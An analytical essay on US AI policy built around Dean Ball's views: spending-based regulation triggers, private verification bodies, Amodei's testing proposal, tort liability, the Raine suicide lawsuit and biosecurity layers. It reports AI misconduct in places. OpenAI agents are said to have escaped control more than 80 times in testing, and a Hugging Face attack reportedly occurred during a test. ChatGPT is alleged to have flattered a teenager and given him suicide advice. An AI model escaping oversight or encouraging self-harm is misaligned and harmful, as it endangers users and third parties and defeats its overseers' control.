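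Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. In their sample wording, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball told Wiblin that companies already track research spending because it is tax-deductible, so if anything they have a reason to overstate it.

Two imaginary companies show how the spending test and the compute test differ. The first sells $2 billion of software a year and spends $1.5 billion on AI research, but it builds its systems out of many small reasoning models, each trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. It falls under the spending test but not the compute test. The reverse is true of the second, a start-up that spends most of its $300 million budget on a single training run of 2 × 10^26 operations.

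SB 53 would handle both cases rather badly. It uses a company-level test, revenue, only to decide how strict the duties are for a company that has already passed the compute test. The first company would not pass the compute test, so it would have no duties whatever its revenue, and the start-up would have only the lighter duties. Revenue is also an odd measure, because a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would count as small. Research spending would be a better second test.

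The start-up is a real problem for Ball, especially if it releases its model for anyone to download. He and Ramakrishnan admit that if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier, their trigger will miss some of them, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily on making society more resilient. They worry less that large companies will split themselves up to stay under the limit, because courts already know how to disregard such arrangements and there are few companies to watch.

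They also mention triggers that combine the two tests. For disclosure, it probably makes sense to cover any company that meets either test, because publishing a report costs little and covering a few companies too many does little harm. The choice would matter more for stricter duties. SB 53 at least requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

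### Why he distrusts a central regulator

SB 1047 originally proposed a government body to oversee the frontier AI companies. Ball called this "very dangerous", although he accepted that somebody should oversee them. He said teachers, actors, therapists and others whose jobs AI threatens will fight back with every power the government has. He worried that they would want to use this body too, and that an office lawmakers created to prevent pandemics could end up deciding whether a school may replace a teacher with AI.

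Wiblin told Ball that he expected AI to end up overregulated. Ball replied that he wouldn't necessarily predict that, but he gave examples of the pressure for protective rules. Nevada and Illinois have passed laws to stop chatbots from providing mental health services, which he considered ugly interest-group politics. He said federal safety rules require a person to inspect building sites that a drone could inspect more cheaply. He thought some of this protection might turn out to be healthy, but he wanted society to choose it deliberately.

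These examples don't quite support his conclusion. The therapists got what they wanted from ordinary legislatures, without any frontier AI regulator to capture. If interest groups can do that, not creating a regulator protects AI companies only a little. A narrow law also makes capture harder, since it is difficult to fit protecting teachers' jobs under a definition that requires 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Ball's fear applies better to an agency that can write its own rules. New York may provide a test, because the amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

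### Private supervisors

Ball's alternative was to have private bodies supervise AI companies. He had worked on the idea with Fathom, a nonprofit that calls such bodies independent verification organisations, and he rejoined Fathom after leaving the White House. Several of these bodies would operate, perhaps with different specialities such as robots or general-purpose models, and they would use AI in their work. The government would charter and sometimes audit them. Ball liked this arrangement because officials would not have to understand every model themselves.

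Ball took this method from American bank supervision. A bank examiner who sees a practice that breaks no rule but could become a problem can issue a "matter requiring attention" and come back in, say, six months to check. An AI supervisor might do the same if it found that a company's AI agents had more access to the company's computers than they needed. This suits a fast-changing technology, because nobody has to write a rule for every danger in advance. But bank supervision is secret by design, so it would do little for the public understanding that Ball wanted from transparency, and he would need transparency rules as well.

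The broader idea came from regulatory markets, a concept developed by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. She and Jack Clark proposed applying it to AI in a paper they wrote when both worked at OpenAI. Ball said he was only about 65 to 70% happy with the idea and called it an interesting starting point.

By February 2026 he had a more specific task in mind for these bodies. He wanted private experts to check whether companies keep their own published promises, and expected the time for this to come within a year or two. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he compared SB 53 to a law that made Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors, where nobody would know whether to believe the numbers. He pointed to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first new model after SB 53's transparency rules took effect. Within a day, a safety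 group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI on social media of breaking the law, and no trusted institution could settle the argument. Ball declined to take sides because he was advising an organisation preparing a report on SB 53.

If AI companies pick and pay the private verifiers that supervise them, they may choose lenient ones. Strict verifiers would lose business, and competition between verifiers would make this worse. Ball listed this kind of capture by the industry among the ways the scheme could fail, along with box-ticking, costs that keep out new companies, and verifiers who join the industry in lobbying against newcomers. Government audits are supposed to prevent leniency, but officials have to know enough about AI to recognise it, and Ball's case for private bodies rests partly on the government's trouble in hiring such people. The plan could still work, because checking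 a handful of verifiers is easier than checking every model, but it would still need expert officials.

Ball also suggested that insurers could require verification before covering an AI company. The insurer would then choose the verifier, and would lose money if the verifier were careless. This would address leniency better than government audits would, at least for losses that the insurer would have to pay. Ball disclosed that he advised an AI insurance start-up and owned a small share of it.

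Two states have now acted, in quite different ways. California's legislature passed SB 813, which Fathom (2026) sponsored, at the end of August 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that by 11 September the governor had signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary, so the companies that most need checking can choose not to take part.

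Illinois made its audits compulsory. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the text the governor signed, bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. It also requires the company to publish a redacted version of the audit report. These are good rules against bribery, but under this version the company still chooses its auditor and can replace a strict one the following year. Having the state assign auditors at random would deal with this better.

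### Whether disclosure is still enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, once supported transparency laws for much the same reason as Ball. In 2023 and 2024 he thought serious dangers were coming but nobody knew their exact form, so a detailed law would probably create useless paperwork and miss the worst risks. He expected disclosure to provide the evidence for a better law later. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time for that law. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he thought had put banks, infrastructure and national security at risk. He believed biological dangers might soon follow.

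Amodei wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. An outside tester would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only for unacceptable risks of these four kinds, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei would accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects, so he and Ball could agree on this kind of institution but disagree about its powers.

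Ball cannot easily dismiss this argument, because Amodei followed Ball's own method of waiting until the danger was visible and then writing a rule to fit it. Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since strict testing would burden a rich company like his less than its smaller rivals. That interest is a reason to read his proposal carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

Four months earlier, in February, Ball had acknowledged that there were no mandatory safety or security standards for frontier models, and no specific limits on what companies could do with systems that had helped to improve themselves. He still opposed such standards for the time being because he doubted that officials could design any that would improve on what the companies already did, and he thought a bad attempt would probably make safety worse. He preferred to keep trusting the companies while somebody checked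 that they kept their word.

Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model with dangerous hacking skills as long as it monitors the users. Ball's verifier would confirm that the monitoring exists, and the company would pass. Amodei's tester would check whether the model is still too dangerous, and if so, the government could stop the release. Amodei has the better case here, because a company can fully comply with a framework that doesn't prevent dangerous releases.

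His proposal has its own gap, because a power to block releases can't stop a model from causing harm before release. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during a test. A verifier who checked whether OpenAI had isolated its agents might have prevented it. The June controls on Anthropic's models also gave Ball some new support for his low opinion of officials' judgement.

But Ball's comparison with accounting weakens his case here. Walmart can't write its own accounting principles. Its auditors check its books against common ones, which a private board writes under the oversight of a federal agency. Ball hoped that verifiers would help the industry develop technical standards over time, which would bring him closer to Amodei if those standards ever became binding. In his February essay, he doesn't say what should happen when a verifier finds that a company has kept every promise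 but is about to release something dangerous.

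## Liability and its limits

The other tool Ball would use now is liability law, which already exists. When a product injures someone in America, the victim can sue the maker without waiting for an agency to write a rule. A company that expects to lose such cases has a reason to make its product safer.

Ball used to sound more hostile to lawsuits. In February 2025, he warned in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, could bring the software industry's dynamism to "a dramatic halt". Software companies had mostly escaped such liability, partly because their contracts with customers disclaim responsibility. But no law exempts AI, so he expected judges to start applying tort law to it whether or not legislators acted. By the time he spoke to Wiblin, he considered liability a good mechanism for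 a "transitional period" in which nobody really knows how to govern AI.

### How a court would decide

Under a negligence standard, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite, which can hurt other people even when the person in charge takes every precaution. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that the law should treat the development of frontier AI the same way.

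Wiblin asked whether an AI company would have to pay if somebody used its model, against its wishes, to cause a pandemic. Ball's answer was "quite possibly yes", but he said it would depend on the facts:

- whether the court applied negligence or strict liability;
- under negligence, how much care the company took compared with its competitors and with industry standards;
- whether the user had jailbroken the model, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safeguards;
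- how the user made the pathogen;
- how much the model's help added to what other AI systems, or sources other than AI, would have provided.

He expected such a case to take years and cost millions of dollars. Strict liability would make it simpler because the victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that the model made a difference. That could be very hard if the attacker had downloaded an open model, because the developer would have no record of the conversation.

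### The Raine case

Ball's main example was a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) also lists the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had given their son practical advice on suicide and offered to help him write a note. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, as Fortune (2025) reported.

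In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball wrote that he could hardly see the case as anything but the tort system "working as designed". He thought one of the main underlying problems was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and go along with them. Legislators had put enormous effort into AI laws that didn't mention it. Researchers had better methods for measuring whether a model could help make a bioweapon than for deciding how it should treat a troubled teenager, and Ball included his own writing in this criticism. Unlike a legislature, a court can respond to a harm that nobody predicted, as long as the victim can prove it.

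On the podcast, Ball went further and said that children's safety appears nowhere in the EU's AI Act, SB 1047, President Biden's executive order on AI, his administration's AI Bill of Rights or Ball's own Action Plan. That is wrong about at least three of them. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age and distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Biden's order called for work on preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material, and the AI Bill of Rights treats data about minors as sensitive.

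None of these documents describes a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself, as Ball could point out, but the European ban might cover one anyway because it applies to a system's effects as well as its purpose. The ban took effect in February 2025, though it did not protect a boy in California. Ball mocked the AI Act for being vague, but the vagueness is useful here because a broadly worded rule can sometimes cover a harm that its drafters did not have in mind.

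Ball's argument about OpenAI's response was better supported. By the time of the interview, the company was introducing parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages, and had said it would contact parents in some cases. Ball pointed out that social media companies had refused to take such steps for years. He attributed the difference to Section 230, an American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own product, so he thought AI companies lacked that protection.

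Early rulings mostly support him on the law. In an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In June 2026 a German court, whose rulings do not bind American judges, held Google liable for its AI search summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities", according to *AI and Liability* by the security expert Schneier (2026).

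Liability alone may not have produced the safety changes. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and several other companies to explain how they protect children, and Adam's father testified before the Senate. The contrast with social media has also weakened. Meta reached a major settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 despite Section 230. Two months later, eight states sued OpenAI, evidently unsatisfied with its quick response. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble those against Meta.

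OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Ball had warned that the complaint gave only one side's account. A year later, several families were suing OpenAI in a San Francisco court over deaths, and it was still unclear whether the company could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

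Besides money, Adam's parents asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, end conversations about methods of suicide and submit to an independent audit every quarter. Ball observed that these demands amount to public policy. A judge who granted them would be writing rules for a very large number of users based on one case. Other courts might follow the precedent for decades, so lock-in is a problem for courts too. Ball's history of liability illustrates this, since judges, juries and legal scholars built America's strict liability system largely without a vote.

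Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, draws the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty that Ball cites. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), which defends liability against him, Frazier argues that it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms of AI are still forming. He has a point about negligence, because a court can't easily compare a company with industry standards that don't exist yet. Ball accepted part of this argument. He wanted technical standards for how chatbots should treat children and people in distress, and probably a statute to guide judges in applying tort law to AI. That would make liability more predictable, but it would also rely on legislators, whose guesses Ball distrusts.

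### Damage larger than the company

Wiblin had heard the standard objection that lawsuits can't deter a company from enabling a pandemic, because the damage might be tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars, more than any company could pay. But he thought the threat of bankruptcy should still deter companies somewhat. Ball partly agreed. He said that once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, larger damages can't ruin it any further, so it has little reason to spend money on preventing the worst outcomes.

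In a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. They also buy too little insurance, because it would cover losses they would otherwise leave to their victims.

The following example is the author's own, with illustrative numbers. An AI company is worth $1 trillion. A precaution that costs $20 billion would cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. For society, the precaution is worth 0.5% of $20 trillion, or $100 billion, five times its cost. But the company can lose only $1 trillion, so under strict liability the precaution is worth 0.5% of that, or $5 billion, to the company. Taking the precaution would therefore leave it $15 billion worse off.

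Negligence works somewhat better here, as Shavell's analysis predicts. A court would probably find it unreasonable to skip a precaution worth five times its cost. If the company took the precaution, it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, so it would avoid the whole 1% chance of losing $1 trillion. Avoiding that chance is worth $10 billion, which is still less than the precaution costs. For the precaution to save it money on average, the company would have to be worth more than $2 trillion under negligence and more than $4 trillion under strict liability.

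The prospect of bankruptcy would justify any equally effective precaution that cost less than $5 billion, so Wiblin was right that it gives the company some incentive to be careful. The calculation also leaves out motives other than money. The people who run the company would have to live through the pandemic too. But Ball had concluded in his February essay that liability alone is a weak incentive against disasters of this size, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

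Ball drew a comparison with oil tankers, which can cause spills that cost far more than any reasonable company could pay. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed a law in 1990 rather than leave that problem to lawsuits. The law required tanker owners to prove they could pay for a certain amount of damage, and new tankers to have double hulls.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has tried to make liability work better instead. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* introduces him as arguing that liability may be the best tool for shaping what AI developers do. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil proposed requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer with its own money at stake would charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. This would help, but no insurer has $20 trillion either. Ball suggested a collective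 scheme like the one for American nuclear power, in which every reactor operator contributes after a serious accident. That gives the operators a reason to watch one another, although the law also caps what they owe.

Weil's second proposal was for punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation. If a company's carelessness caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would also charge the company for the larger risk, while it still had money to pay.

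In the example above, the company couldn't pay for $19 trillion of the disaster, and 1% of that is $190 billion. Suppose that the same carelessness has a 50% chance of causing a small accident first, and that the precaution would halve this chance too. Punitive damages of $380 billion for the small accident would then fully restore the missing incentive. But if the chance of a small accident were only 10%, the damages would have to be $1.9 trillion, and the company couldn't pay those either. So Weil's idea works only for dangers that are likely to cause a smaller accident first. American courts would also have to change their approach, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For an accident that did $100 million of harm, this would usually keep punitive damages below $1 billion.

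### Liability that drives out useful products

But Ball also worried that liability could drive useful products off the market. He told Wiblin that vaccines were good for society on the whole, yet liability was part of the reason their manufacture "died" in America in the 1970s. "Died" is too strong, because some manufacturers stayed in the market while others left over the lawsuits. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured people without a normal lawsuit.

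A vaccine also protects people who never buy it, so the manufacturer can't charge for all the illness the vaccine prevents, even though it pays for the injuries the vaccine causes. Ball thought this might be true of AI, too. Suppose a medical model earns its developer $1 billion and gives patients another $10 billion of benefits, but causes $2 billion of harm. Society is much better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw it.

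Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author on entity-based regulation, thinks this is a reason to prefer a negligence standard. A court deciding whether a company behaved reasonably can consider the benefits to other people, whereas strict liability largely ignores them. This is a good argument for ordinary uses of AI, but it doesn't address the problem of a company that can't pay damages.

Ball worries that liability may be too harsh on a useful product that causes many modest injuries and too weak against one enormous disaster. Making it stricter or more lenient would solve one problem and worsen the other. In his February essay, he considered protecting companies from lawsuits if they met agreed safety standards or accepted a regulator. He also imagined AI systems negotiating contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its customers, but admitted that these would probably not cover catastrophes.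 A reader added that the contracts don't settle what a careless developer owes an injured bystander who never signed one.

### Defences against a biological attack

Ball did not want to rely on lawsuits to prevent a pandemic, and only some of his layers of defence would need new laws.

The first defence is the AI model. He wanted developers to monitor how people use their models, pass suspicious cases to a human and be able to contact the police very quickly. He compared this to the payment company Stripe, which looks at many signs of fraud and, when it isn't sure, adds another check instead of refusing the payment. Developers can do this without a new law, and the fear of being sued gives them some reason to. But this defence is weakest for open models, because their developers can't monitor how people use them.

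The second defence is screening by companies that make DNA to order. Ball wanted them to check both what each sequence could do and who was buying it, since a virologist may have a legitimate reason to order something dangerous. In government, he had worked on updating a federal framework for such checks. He acknowledged that a determined person could get around them, for example by splitting up an order. This defence does need law, because screening costs a supplier money that its rivals can save by not screening, and the customers who most want to avoid it will look for a supplier that doesn't do it. The federal framework worked mainly through conditions on research grants, which don't apply to private buyers.

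If both fail, routine genetic sequencing could detect a new pathogen early, and better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could slow its spread indoors. Sequencing mostly needs public money, because no company can sell an early warning to everyone it protects. Ball thought there might one day be an indoor clean air act. The last defence is the ability to design, make and distribute a vaccine quickly. This also needs public money, and probably a law that limits liability, like the one that covered COVID vaccines. These measures would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon, so they fit Ball's preference for policies he won't regret.

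### Whether lawsuits can replace regulation

The idea that liability might be enough without regulation is old, but by September 2026 a growing number of people on the libertarian right were using it to argue against AI rules. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) responded to an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale that David Sacks had promoted. Marcus agreed with them that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but he didn't think this made regulation unnecessary. He doubted commercial flying would be safe without detailed rules, and aviation has both liability and regulation.

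Marcus had made the same argument to the Senate in 2023. Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies instead of creating an agency, which he thought the industry would capture. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress. The question was fair, but it didn't resolve the problem of slow litigation. Marcus reports that Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

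Ball is closer to Marcus than to Sacks on whether to regulate. He told Wiblin that markets, insurance and liability will not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and he called the possibility that a company can't pay for the harm it causes "the canonical argument for regulation". He disagrees with Marcus mainly about when to regulate and how much. California has moved away from using AI safety legislation to strengthen liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm.

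California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, will test what older laws can do. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair competition and being a public nuisance. He says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but then refused to give details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

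The case shows why ordinary liability works poorly for near misses. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but these are probably small compared with the danger that the attack revealed. Weil designed his punitive damages for this kind of accident. Bonta can avoid the difficulty because he is suing on behalf of the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

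He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each of 10 million users the company had misled, it would be $25 billion. A company can't sensibly decide how much to spend on safety when the possible penalty varies by a factor of 125,000. A statute could specify in advance how to count violations.

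An order to change OpenAI's practices may therefore matter more than the money. But if Bonta wins one, a judge will have to decide how an AI company should isolate and monitor its agents, and somebody will have to check that OpenAI complies. They would be doing much of what a regulator would do, but for only one company and only after the accident.
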